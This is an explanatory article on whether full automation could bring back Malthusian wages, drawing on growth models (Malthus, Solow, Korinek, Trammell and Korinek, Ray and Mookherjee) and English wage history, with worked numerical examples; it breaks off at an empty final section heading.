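# Would full automation bring back Malthusian economics? Wages, subsistence and growth when machines can do all work

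## Malthusian growth, modern growth and full automation

Malthusian economics is the theory of economies in which population growth uses up the gains from better technology. It is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman who argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that income per person could not rise permanently. Malthus was wrong about the next two centuries, at least for the countries that industrialised, but his theory has held up better as an account of the centuries before 1798.

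Artificial intelligence and robotics have revived interest in Malthus's argument. Full automation is a state in which machines can do every kind of work at a cost that makes them worth using. A machine worker is whatever software, computers and robots it takes to do the work of one person. Children take nearly two decades to grow into workers, and parents in rich countries choose to have few of them, but factories could produce machine workers about as fast as investors would pay for them. Full automation might therefore bring back the condition on which Malthus based his argument, a supply of workers that grows whenever a worker brings in more than the worker costs. It is harder to say whether low wages would return as well.

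### The Malthusian loop

CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, part of an online economics textbook, describes the theory as a loop. Farming technology improves, so each farmer grows more. Better-fed families raise more children. The land does not expand, so each farmer in the next generation works a smaller plot and grows less. Population keeps rising until income falls back to subsistence, the level at which people have just enough to live and replace themselves. The wage that provides this income is called the subsistence wage.

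A small numerical case makes the loop easier to follow. Let A stand for the level of technology, and suppose that

output = A × √(people × land)

with 100 units of land and a subsistence income of 1. When A is 1, a population of 100 produces 100 units, or 1 each, and stays where it is. A population of 64 would produce 80 units, or 1.25 each, and would grow. A population of 144 would produce only 120, or 0.83 each, and would shrink. So the economy settles at 100 people from either side. Now let technology double.

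| Stage | A | People | Output | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Just after it | 2 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| Some generations later | 2 | 225 | 300 | 1.33 |
| Settled again | 2 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

Technology is twice as good, and population and total output have both quadrupled, but the average person is as poor as before. A Malthusian economy can grow a great deal, but it cannot keep income per worker above subsistence.

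CORE Econ gives an example of a milder shock with the same outcome. A better plough raises income from 500 to 600 kg of grain per farmer, the number of farmers then grows from 1,500 to 2,100, and income returns to 500 kg. This result assumes that extra workers on the same land lower output per worker and that population rises when living standards do. But if technology doubled every ten years, no human population could grow fast enough to keep up, and income would stay above subsistence for as long as the improvements continued.

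### Marginal product, fixed factors and returns to scale

The example above shares output equally, as if every family owned its plot. Where workers and landowners are different people, the wage depends on the marginal product of labour, which is the extra output from one more worker. This can be well below the average output per worker. In an imaginary farm economy from CORE Econ, 800 farmers grow 504,000 kg of grain and 1,000 farmers grow 587,000 kg. The larger group averages 587 kg per farmer, but the 200 extra farmers add only 83,000 kg, or 415 kg each. In a competitive market the wage would be close to 415 kg, because an employer who paid more would lose money on the last worker and one who paid less would lose workers to a rival. The landowners receive the rest of the harvest.

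With the square-root formula, the marginal product of labour is always half of output per person. The 100 people who live on 1 unit each therefore earn 0.5 in wages and 0.5 in rent on their own land. If they lost the land, their wage alone could not support them, and the population would shrink to 25. At that point the wage would be 1, and the landowners would receive half of all output. Doubling A would still quadruple the population, in this case from 25 to 100 landless people.

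Land in these examples is a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot multiply. Fixed factors determine an economy's returns to scale, meaning how output responds when all the inputs that can be multiplied are doubled. Returns are constant if output also doubles, decreasing if it less than doubles, and increasing if it more than doubles. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, illustrates constant returns by imagining a copy of the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and field. The two planets together must produce twice as much as one. When doubling the workers and tools less than doubles output, the reason is usually that some other input did not double. In an economy that gives equal weight to labour, capital and land, doubling labour and capital on the same land raises output by only 59 per cent, so output per worker falls by about a fifth. Returns can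 also be increasing, because a larger workforce may come up with more inventions.

### Modern growth

The standard model of growth since the Industrial Revolution is the Solow model, named after the American economist Robert Solow. It replaces land with capital (machines, buildings and tools), which people can add to by saving. It also assumes that income doesn't affect births, so the number of workers grows slowly whatever the wage.

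Suppose output is the square root of capital times effective labour, where effective labour is the number of workers multiplied by a technology level B. There are 100 workers, they save a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the capital wears out each year. With B at 1, the economy settles at 1,600 units of capital and 400 of output. Saving is then 80 a year, which replaces the 80 that wears out, and income is 4 per worker. If B then doubles, output immediately rises to 566. Saving now exceeds wear, so capital builds up to 3,200 and output reaches 800. Income per worker has risen from 4 to 8, and the wage (again half of output per worker) from 2 to 4.

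In both models, better technology raises income at once. In the Malthusian model, the population then slowly grows until the gain is gone, whereas in the Solow model, capital slowly accumulates and adds to the gain. But capital accumulation cannot sustain growth without further improvements in technology. If B stays at 1, output stays at 400 for ever. Trammell and Korinek (2020) reach the same conclusion under more general assumptions in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of the theory: wages grow at the rate at which technology makes labour more effective, as long as saving is high enough for capital to keep pace.

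Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, attribute the move from Malthusian to modern growth to two causes. Capital and technology outpaced what people needed to survive, and parents chose to have fewer children than they could feed. They add that nothing guarantees this will last. The second cause matters more here because nobody has an equivalent reason to limit the number of machine workers, and a firm that can rent one out for more than it costs will want another.

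The labour share is the fraction of total income that workers receive as wages. It is one half in the examples above that use a square root, and roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Total wage income is the labour share multiplied by output, so it need not fall when the labour share does if output grows enough. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, models an extreme scenario in which the labour share drops from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030. Output in that scenario is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without it, as Tabarrok (2026) stresses in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. However, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in the same scenario.

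How the labour share changes as machines become plentiful depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by using 2 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. It is zero for left and right shoes, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they get, and infinite for perfect substitutes, because buyers take whichever is cheaper.

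When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below one, they are gross complements, and the input that becomes plentiful loses income share because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and the plentiful input gains share. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case with food, which took a larger part of people's budgets when there was less of it. They also cite estimates that put the elasticity between labour and capital well below one in many times and places, but those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people. The elasticity is infinite or close to it between a person and a machine that can do everything the person can, and no employer will pay the person more than the machine costs for the same work.

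### Korinek's three ages

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, the economist Anton Korinek (2024) organizes this history by which input is scarce and which ones people can reproduce. In the formulas below, F stands for any rule that turns inputs into output.

| Age | Scarce | Reproducible | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Land | People | A × F(land, people) | At subsistence |
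| Industrial | People | Capital | A × F(capital, people) | Rise with technology |
| AI | Perhaps land, energy and raw materials | Capital and machine workers | A × F(capital, people + machine workers) | Fall, in Korinek's view |

In the Malthusian age, each additional worker produced just enough to feed one person, so losing that worker would have left everyone else no worse off economically. The Industrial Revolution made labour the scarce input, and Korinek estimates that output and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold as a result. The plus sign in the third formula is new. It adds machine workers to human workers, so investment can increase labour as well as capital.

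Korinek concludes from the third formula that growth speeds up, since no fixed factor holds output back, and that wages fall as machines accumulate. The formula supports the first conclusion, but the second needs a further assumption. In earlier work, Korinek and Stiglitz find that if ordinary capital grows in step with the machine workforce, so that each worker has as much equipment as before, the human wage may not change, even while the human share of income shrinks towards zero. For wages to fall, either machine workers must multiply faster than the factories, roads and tools they work with, or some factor of production must be fixed.

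Korinek's candidates for that factor include land, energy and raw materials, along with original works of art and anything that patents and copyright keep artificially scarce. Advanced Nvidia chips do not qualify, even though one cost around $60,000 when Korinek was writing, because manufacturers can make more of them. Korinek expected the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years. A higher price for land may lead builders to use it more sparingly, but it does not create more land. The third age resembles the first only to the extent that inputs of this kind matter.

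### Three meanings of a return to Malthus

People who warn of a new Malthusian age may mean any of three outcomes. Human wages could fall below subsistence. Machine workers could multiply until each earns only enough to cover the cost of its energy, repairs and eventual replacement. Or the economy could stop growing.

The earlier farm economy, with 100 units of land and technology at A = 2, can also show how the three outcomes could occur separately. Its population now stays at 25, as in a modern country where births no longer follow income. Everyone owns an equal share of the land, and labour earns its marginal product. Without machines, output is 100 and the wage is 2, twice the subsistence level. Machine workers then become available, each with an upkeep of 0.5. Owners add machines as long as each one earns more than its upkeep, so they stop at 375. Output rises to 400, and the wage of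 every worker, human or machine, is 0.5. If technology then stands still, all three outcomes occur together.

Human wages can fall below subsistence while output is still growing. Partway through the build-up, with 200 machine workers, the human wage is 0.67, which is already below subsistence. The machines still earn a third more than their upkeep, so owners keep building them and output keeps rising. If technology improves fast enough, the machine population may never catch up with it, and this situation can last for a long time.

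Next, suppose that machine workers are costly to run, with an upkeep of 1.25 each. Owners stop adding them at 39. Each machine then earns just enough to cover its upkeep, as workers do in Malthus, but the human wage is also 1.25, which people can live on. Output can still grow, because each doubling of A quadruples it once the number of machines has adjusted, while the wage stays at 1.25.

Growth can also end without either of the other two outcomes. If machine workers cost 0.5 to run, a law caps their number at 39, and technology has stopped improving, output stays at 160. People earn 1.25, comfortably above subsistence, and the machines earn well over twice their upkeep.

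When all workers are people, wages can't stay below subsistence indefinitely, because hunger eventually shrinks the workforce and pushes pay back up. Barnett points out that full automation removes this limit. The new lower limit is the cost of maintaining a machine worker, and if that is less than a person needs to live on, wages can remain below human subsistence.

People's incomes can rise even as their wages fall, however, if they also own land. In the case where the wage fell from 2 to 0.5, the 25 people owned the land, and their rents rose from 2 to 8 each when 375 machines were added. Each person's total income therefore rose from 4 to 8.5. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes a similar outcome, in which the machines receive only their upkeep and people receive their wages plus all the rent from land and other fixed resources.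 But if one of them owned all the land, the other 24 would have only 0.5 each to live on, half of what they need, even though the economy would produce four times as much as before.

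## The historical record: subsistence wages, their end and earlier displacement by machines

If population growth uses up the gains from better technology, then a pre-industrial country with good land or advanced farming should have had more people than its neighbours, but not richer people. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, give the examples of China, where farmers got high yields from each acre but still lived at subsistence, and Ireland, where the potato allowed the population to grow rapidly in the century before the Great Famine without making people better off. Economists can always find a few cases that suit a theory, so a fair test has to cover many countries.

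### Population density and income up to 1500

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, carried out such a test for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. A large population may itself produce better technology, so instead of comparing the two directly, they used the number of years since each region took up farming, a cause of technical progress that lay far in the past. Early farmers could feed people who did other work, such as scribes and craftsmen, which gave their societies a head start that lasted into the Middle Ages. As a further check, Ashraf and Galor predicted the date of the switch to farming from the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate.

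Across 147 countries, population density in 1500 was about 1.1 per cent higher for each 1 per cent increase in the length of a country's farming history, and about 0.6 per cent higher for each 1 per cent increase in land productivity. Income estimates exist for far fewer countries, so Ashraf and Galor compared the effects on density and income within that smaller group. The table gives the percentage change associated with each 1 per cent increase.

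| Year | Countries | Longer farming history: density | Longer farming history: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

None of the effects on income differs significantly from zero, but this is weak evidence that they were zero because the sample has so few countries. The margin of error for 1500 is wide enough to include an income effect of about 0.4 from a longer farming history, a third of the effect on density.

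The income figures are also a problem. They come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and if he filled gaps in the records by assuming that people everywhere lived at about the same level, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor reply that the figures vary a good deal between countries and over time. They also gave less weight to countries with identical figures, and the income effects stayed small. Better technology probably raised population density much more than income, but the comparison between countries doesn't show how far above hunger people lived.

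### Wages after the Black Death

England's records show how the loop worked. Repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels, as Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson found in *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025).

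To measure how much the scarcity of workers raised pay, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 had tried to hold wages at their old level. Each 1 per cent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 per cent, so losing half the workforce would raise them by about 60 per cent. They estimate that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, so population explains almost all of the rise and fall in wages. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, show that land rents moved in the opposite direction to wages, rising as the population recovered.

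Wages took a very long time to come back down. Hansen and Prescott find that they were still more than 50 per cent above normal in the century after 1410. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade to population growth, so England needed more than a century to recover even half of the population lost to a plague. Because population responded so slowly, a few centuries of modest technical progress could keep wages several times higher than at other times. Malthus's theory may therefore be right about where wages end up but still be a poor guide to what most workers earned during their lives.

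How well people lived also depended on how many days they worked. Historians usually estimate annual income by multiplying a daily wage by 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead collected 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and added the value of the food and lodging that usually came with the job. They assumed labourers could choose between daily and annual contracts, so both must have paid about the same over a year. On that assumption, a medieval day labourer worked fewer than 150 days a year, and a labourer during the Industrial Revolution worked well over 300.

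These figures make the "golden age" that followed the plague look less prosperous, because high daily wages for half a year's work do not make a high income. They also place the start of sustained income growth earlier, in the late sixteenth century. Humphries and Weisdorf found in *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850* that women did not share in the golden age at all. But the short working year doesn't necessarily mean that people were poor. Some medieval labourers stopped work once they had earned a certain amount of cash, which people close to starving could not have done.

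Even the wage the economy eventually returned to could have been well above the minimum for survival. In Ashraf and Galor's version of the Malthusian model, parents spend a fixed share of their income on children, and the population is stable when each adult raises one child. If a child costs 20 units to raise and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, income settles at 100. If they spend a tenth, it settles at 200, and better technology doesn't change either level. A society in which people marry late and have few children can therefore be Malthusian and fairly comfortable. Galor and Weil cite evidence that marriages in England rose and fell with real wages between 1551 and 1801.

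Slow population growth and late marriage could both keep human wages above the bare minimum, but neither would protect the earnings of machine workers.

### Why wages finally rose

Economists have several explanations for the end of the Malthusian pattern. Full automation would reverse some of the causes they identify and leave others in place.

Hansen and Prescott attribute the end of subsistence wages to a shift in production away from land. Their model has two ways of making the same good. Farms use labour, capital and land, with weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, while factories use only labour and capital, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If labour and capital both double, farm output rises by 62 per cent and factory output by 100 per cent. Both methods improve steadily for reasons outside the model.

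At first the factory method is so unproductive that anyone who used it would lose money, so everyone farms. Better farming leads to more people, and wages stay flat. Because wages are flat, the cost of running a factory does not rise while the factory method keeps improving. Eventually factories become profitable, and labour and capital start to move into them. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, farms use less than 1 per cent of labour and capital after three generations of 35 years each. From then on, extra workers no longer crowd the land, and wages grow with technology.

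The declining value of land fits this account. American farmland was worth 88 per cent of a year's GDP in 1870 and 9 per cent in 1990. Bouscasse and colleagues likewise attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, since steam power reduced the amount of land needed to produce energy. However, Hansen and Prescott chose the factory method's rate of improvement to match growth after the Second World War and took the link between income and population growth from historical data. Their model therefore shows how an economy could escape its dependence on land, but not why technology improved or why births eventually fell.

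Machine labour would not in itself reverse this escape. Machine workers do not need food, and factories can employ them as easily as people. In the simulation, wages rise even while the human population doubles every 35 years, so a growing workforce need not bring back Malthusian wages if production depends little on land. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at less than 5 per cent today, with no clear upward trend. But today's economy has only a few billion workers. A much larger machine workforce would also need land and energy, which could become scarce again.

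Galor and Weil concentrate on births. In their model, faster technical change makes education more valuable. Children can learn farming methods by watching their parents if the methods stay the same for generations, but when methods keep changing, the parents' knowledge goes out of date and people who can judge new methods for themselves earn more. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating each one better. Educated children then improve technology further, which makes education still more valuable.

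This did not happen immediately. Total output in the United Kingdom grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the 120 years after 1700, but population grew by 0.7 per cent, so most of the early gains went into supporting more people. Fertility in England and Wales peaked only in 1871. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. Over roughly the same period, schooling lengthened from 2.3 years for people born just after 1800 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. These figures fit the theory, but they don't prove that education was the cause. In an earlier paper, Galor and Weil had pointed to the rise in women's wages relative to men's, which made it more expensive to take time off work to raise children.

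The fall in births, whatever its cause, kept the workforce growing slowly, and machine labour would remove that limit. In Galor and Weil's model, parents must choose between more children and better-educated ones because both take up their time. The owner of a trained AI system does not face this choice, because each new copy needs only hardware and power, with no further training.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, so twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. In a Malthusian world, population grows as fast as technology allows, so doubling the population should also double its growth rate.

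The data fit this surprisingly well over the long run. The world had about 265 million people in the year 1000, and the population grew by 0.19 per cent a year over the next century. In 1960 both the population and its growth rate were about eleven times as high. The fit is worse over shorter periods, since wars and plagues sometimes stopped growth for a century.

Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another after the last Ice Age. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, according to a passage quoted in Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*. Kremer's theory predicts this order, but there are only a handful of cases, and these places differed in more than population. Some had far more plants and animals suitable for farming, a difference that Ashraf and Galor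 used to explain technology.

More inventors do not by themselves make anyone richer, because population could grow just as fast as technology. Kremer argues that population can grow only so fast, so as technical progress accelerated, population fell behind and income per person rose, and once people were rich enough they had fewer children. Machine labour would remove the limit on workforce growth that allowed incomes to rise. But more inventors would still produce more inventions, and this effect would be stronger if machines could do research. An economy with billions of machine researchers might therefore have both a workforce that grows extremely fast and technology that improves fast enough to stay ahead of it.

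### Ricardo and the English wage earner

People have worried about machines replacing workers since the Industrial Revolution. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson traces economists' recognition of the problem to 1821. That year David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the time, added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously believed that machinery was good for every class, and he used the chapter to explain why he had been wrong.

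Ricardo's example is a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on supporting workers, who produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes the £2,000 of profit and starts again. One year, half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities. After taking the usual £2,000, the capitalist has only £5,500 left to employ people the following year. The capitalist is as rich as before, because the machine makes up the difference, but the money for wages has fallen by more than half.

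Many later economists doubted that this could happen in a competitive market. Paul Samuelson's article "Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery" (1988) showed that it could, and that an invention can profit its owner while reducing both the demand for labour and total output. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar modern problem, in which owners shift their capital from equipment that people use to robots that work without them.

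These arguments show that machines can harm workers, but not that they usually do. Ricardo allowed that higher profits might lead owners to save more and so hire more people later, and Hanson observes that machines have mostly raised the demand for labour since then. This later hiring depends on some jobs being ones that only people can do. Under full automation, owners could spend their extra savings on machine workers instead.

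English wages in Ricardo's lifetime gave some grounds for pessimism. Bouscasse and colleagues find that real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity rose substantially. Some other wage series extend this stagnation a few decades into the nineteenth century. Economic historians call the stagnation Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that capitalists were taking nearly all the gains. Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of the labour share give his claim some support. The share fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to less than 60 per cent during early industrialisation, as labour-saving machines spread, and then recovered to 65 per cent. They also estimate that annual incomes kept rising during the Industrial Revolution, but labourers worked many more days to earn them, and women who could not work long hours fell behind.

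Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth instead. Technology was raising the demand for labour, but the number of workers was also growing quickly, and land was still important enough that extra workers held wages down. They note that the economic historian Robert Allen also found population growth to be a necessary part of the explanation, along with slow investment and the difficulty of replacing workers with capital. A falling labour share and a growing population could both have contributed.

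The explanations differ over why the pause ended. In Allen's model, investment eventually caught up with the growing population, so each worker had more capital. Bouscasse and colleagues give more weight to the declining importance of land. If Allen is right, the recovery is a poor guide to full automation, because it depended on capital growing faster than labour. Once investors can buy labour as well as capital, capital may not outgrow labour again. The explanation based on land is more hopeful, provided that machine workers do not make land scarce again.

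### The working horse

Machines have almost completely replaced the labour of horses. Hanson points out that technology first made horses more useful, for example by giving them carriages to pull, and later replaced them with cars. Railways took over long journeys but created work for horses carrying goods and passengers to and from stations. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, some seventy years after the first passenger railways. By 1924, as motor vehicles spread, fewer than two million were left.

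Horses could still pull carts as well as before. At a low enough price, it would have been profitable to use every one of them, but for many horses that price no longer covered feed and stabling. In the terms used for people, their wage had fallen below subsistence, and the population shrank because owners stopped replacing the animals that died. Meanwhile the economy kept growing. The example also shows that machines can raise the demand for a kind of worker for a long time and later lower it. In 1901, the number of horses had been growing alongside the use of new machines for a century.

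The comparison with horses is limited because horses can do only a few kinds of work, whereas people who lose one job to machines have usually been able to learn another. Full automation would remove this difference, but while automation is only partial, it is a good reason not to expect the same outcome for people.

Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses has risen and fallen with technology and taste since motor vehicles arrived, but has not approached zero. People still pay for riding and racing. Similarly, they may go on paying other people to look after children, play sport or lead religious services even if machines could do these things. But steady total spending does not guarantee everyone a living, because most of it may go to a few outstanding racehorses or athletes.

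The most important difference is that horses owned nothing. When a haulier replaced horses with a lorry, the savings went to the haulier and customers. People can own the machines that replace them. In Hanson's model, income per person can rise rapidly while wages fall, as long as people keep a constant share of the capital. People can also vote for taxes and benefits that spread the income from capital more widely. Someone with no property and no claim on anyone else's income would still be in much the same position as the horses.

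## Endogenous automation: when wages make machine workers worth building

Employers would choose between a person and a machine worker by comparing what each costs for the same work, as hauliers did when they replaced horses with lorries. The arrival of full automation therefore depends on wages as well as engineering. A machine that could do any job might sit unused for decades because it cost ten times a human salary. If wages kept rising, employers would eventually buy it even if engineers never improved it. Automation is endogenous when it happens because wages and machine costs make it profitable.

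If wages rose by 2 per cent a year, that machine would take about 116 years to become as cheap as a person. If its yearly cost also fell by 30 per cent a year, it would take about six. Full automation may therefore happen without a sudden breakthrough, but it could take a very long time.

In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) give the example of a burger chain that still employs cooks. They think the chain could already automate its kitchens but does not because of the relative cost of cooks and machines. They think the same is true of work in general. That was a bold claim in 2021, but the economic argument requires only that such machines be possible at some price.

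### The yearly cost of a machine worker

An employer can compare a machine worker with a salary by working out what the machine costs to own and run for a year:

yearly cost = price × (interest + wear + yearly fall in price) + running costs

Interest is what the buyer pays on a loan, or gives up by not investing the money elsewhere. Wear is the fraction of the machine that a year's use destroys. The fall in price matters because an owner loses money when next year's buyers can get the same machine for less. Running costs include electricity and maintenance.

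Suppose a machine worker costs $20,000 and that price is steady. If interest is 5 per cent and depreciation is 20 per cent, they come to $5,000 a year, and running costs of $1,000 bring the total to $6,000. If people earned $10,000 for the same work, an employer would save $4,000 a year on each person replaced. Employers would keep ordering machines until the wage fell to $6,000 or nobody was left in the job. So human wages for that work can't stay above $6,000, as long as manufacturers can supply enough machines at $20,000 each. The economist Pascual Restrepo derives a similar ceiling from the computing power it takes to replace a worker.

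If the price and the running costs were a tenth as high, the ceiling would be $600 a year, or $1.64 a day, well below an extreme-poverty line of about $3 a day. Goods might also become cheaper in such an economy, so $600 might buy more than it does now.

Rapid progress can keep the ceiling on wages high for a while. If buyers expect the price of the $20,000 machine to fall by 30 per cent over the next year, the machine's yearly cost is $12,000 instead of $6,000. Waiting a year saves a buyer $6,000 on the purchase, so it makes sense to keep employing a person until then. But if the price keeps falling at that rate, the ceiling drops to $8,700 after one year and to about $4,800 after three, below the $6,000 it would have been had the price never changed.

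Interest rates could also rise if investors everywhere wanted to build machine workers at the same time. At 15 per cent interest, the original machine would cost $8,000 a year.

### High wages and labour-saving machines

Trammell and Korinek trace the idea that expensive labour encourages mechanisation back at least to the economic historian John Habakkuk. His *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962) argued that American manufacturers adopted labour-saving machinery sooner than British ones because workers were scarcer and better paid in the United States. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 growth model, firms switch to machines only where wages are high enough to justify the expense, so productive countries mechanise first and move further ahead of the rest. David Hémous and Morten Olsen (2022) used a similar mechanism to explain rising wage inequality, with machines replacing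 less skilled workers as those workers' wages rise. Hanson had already applied the reasoning to machines that could do every job.

There is some modern evidence that a shortage of workers speeds up automation. *Automation and population growth* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2023) compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2013 and found that a 1 per cent increase in population growth went with about 2 per cent slower growth in robot density, the number of robots relative to workers. This fits the theory, but industrial robots do only a few kinds of work, so we can't infer from these figures how high wages would have to rise before employers bought machines that do everything.

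### The threshold for building machine workers

Trammell and Korinek model the decision for a whole economy. Owners can use capital in two ways, as equipment for workers or as machine workers:

output = A × equipment^α × (people + machine workers)^(1 − α)

A is the general level of technology, α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to equipment, and θ (theta) is the number of machine workers that one unit of capital provides. In the example below, α is one third and θ is 0.01, so one machine worker requires 100 units of capital.

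At first there are no machine workers. A unit of capital used as equipment earns α × output ÷ capital. The same unit used as machine labour would earn θ times the wage, and the wage is (1 − α) × output ÷ people. Machine labour becomes the better investment when

capital per person > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

With these numbers the threshold is 100 × ½, or 50 units of capital per person. In a growing Solow-type economy, capital per person rises with technology, so the economy eventually reaches the threshold even if θ never changes. Along the way, the return on equipment and the yearly cost of a machine worker stay roughly constant, while the wage rises towards that cost.

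The table holds A at 4 to show the effect of more capital alone.

| Capital per person | Machine workers per 100 people | Output per person | Wage | Human labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 14.7 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 100 | 33 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 29.5 | 9.8 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 633 | 108.1 | 9.8 | 9% |

With 25 units of capital per person, 100 units earn 15.6 a year as equipment but would earn only 7.8 as a machine worker, so nobody builds one. With 100 units per person and no machine workers, the wage would be 12.4, while 100 units of equipment would earn 6.2. Owners therefore turn a third of their capital into machine workers, which lowers the wage to 9.8.

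From the threshold on, owners divide new capital so that every worker, human or machine, has 50 units of equipment, and the wage stays at 9.8, as in the case Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

Better technology can still raise or lower the wage, depending on what improves. The wage doubles if A doubles, but it falls if θ rises, because machine workers become cheaper. When both improve, the wage rises only if A grows more than α times as fast as θ. If α is one third, a 6 per cent yearly improvement in θ cancels out a 2 per cent yearly improvement in A.

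A tenfold rise in θ reduces the wage in this example from 9.8 to 4.6, a smaller fall than in the dollar example, where making the machine a tenth as expensive lowered the ceiling by nine tenths. The dollar example kept interest at 5 per cent, whereas in Trammell and Korinek's model the return on capital can change. Cheap machine workers draw capital away from equipment, which becomes scarce, and the yearly return on all capital (before wear) rises from about 10 to 46 per cent. This makes each machine worker more expensive to own. A fixed interest rate is a reasonable assumption for one industry or a small country, but not when the whole world is building machine workers.

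Below the threshold, saving alone cannot sustain growth, as in the Solow model. Above it, investment adds machine workers along with the equipment they use, so each extra unit of capital adds as much output as the last. Saving can then sustain growth without better technology, as long as it more than replaces the capital that wears out. When A improves as well, growth speeds up.

### When saving is too low

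Growth may not speed up as soon as employers begin to use machine workers. Suppose people in the example save a fifth of output and a twentieth of capital wears out each year. Once A reaches about 3.4, they accumulate 50 units of capital per person, the point at which employers begin to use machine workers. But saving alone cannot sustain growth until A passes about 10.2. Between those levels, machine workers hold wages down and growth still depends on improving technology.

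Sasaki (2022), in *Growth with Automation Capital and Declining Population*, studied growth when technology does not improve. If people save little, the economy never reaches the threshold and never builds machine workers. If they save somewhat more, machine workers appear, but output per person eventually stops growing and people keep a positive share of income. Growth is permanent only if the saving rate is high, and the labour share then approaches zero.

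Sasaki applied the model to Japan, with households saving 10 per cent of their income. Growth in output per person eventually stops, and workers end up with a fifth of income. Sustained growth requires a saving rate above 12.5 per cent, and at 15 per cent output per person grows by 1.3 per cent a year in the long run. These figures are only illustrative, because Sasaki's assumptions about productivity imply that capital earns about 54 per cent a year before depreciation once machine workers are in use. At a more ordinary return, the required saving rate would be much higher.

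A shrinking population helps, because it leaves more capital for each person. In the model, if the population declined faster than capital wore out, capital per person would rise however little people saved. But Sasaki assumes 7 per cent of capital wears out each year, and Japan's population fell by only 0.19 per cent a year between 2010 and 2020.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that rising wages will eventually make machine workers profitable, provided they can be built at all, however high the cost. Sasaki's results show how much this depends on wages continuing to rise. If general technology stopped improving before then, machines that could do every job might remain too expensive indefinitely.

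### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek assume that a machine worker always costs the same amount of output. But factories may need people to make machine workers, and then higher wages would also make the machines more expensive. The wage could keep rising without ever reaching the cost of a machine worker.

Ray and Mookherjee work out when robots can escape this dependence on human labour. If equipment were almost free and robots did all the work in the robot factories, the factories would have to produce more robot labour than they used up. Ray and Mookherjee call this the self-replication condition.

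In their example, robot production needs both equipment and labour, and even with unlimited equipment one person's labour yields at most two robots. If each robot can do 0.4 of a person's work, ten robots provide the labour of four people and can make at most eight robots, so each round produces fewer robots than the last. If each robot can do 0.6 of a person's work, ten robots can make up to twelve. The threshold is one half, so robots can reproduce themselves without being as good as people. If equipment can replace labour easily enough in robot-making (an elasticity of substitution of one or more), robots can always reproduce themselves.

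If a robot does less than half of a person's work, nobody in the example builds robots, people keep half of all income, and growth stops unless technology improves. Above one half, both the price of a robot and the wage have upper limits. The wage limit is about 110 times the yearly rent on a unit of equipment when a robot does 0.6 of a person's work, and just under six times that rent when a robot is as good as a person.

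In Ray and Mookherjee's more general model, wages can rise past such a limit. The cost of robots caps wages separately in each job, and the cap is high where one person does the work of many robots. If there is always some such job, consumers keep buying what it produces, and retraining costs stay bounded, all human wages can grow without limit, while income from capital grows even faster. But wages stop rising if robots are at least a certain fraction as productive as people in every job.

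### Lower wages and new tasks

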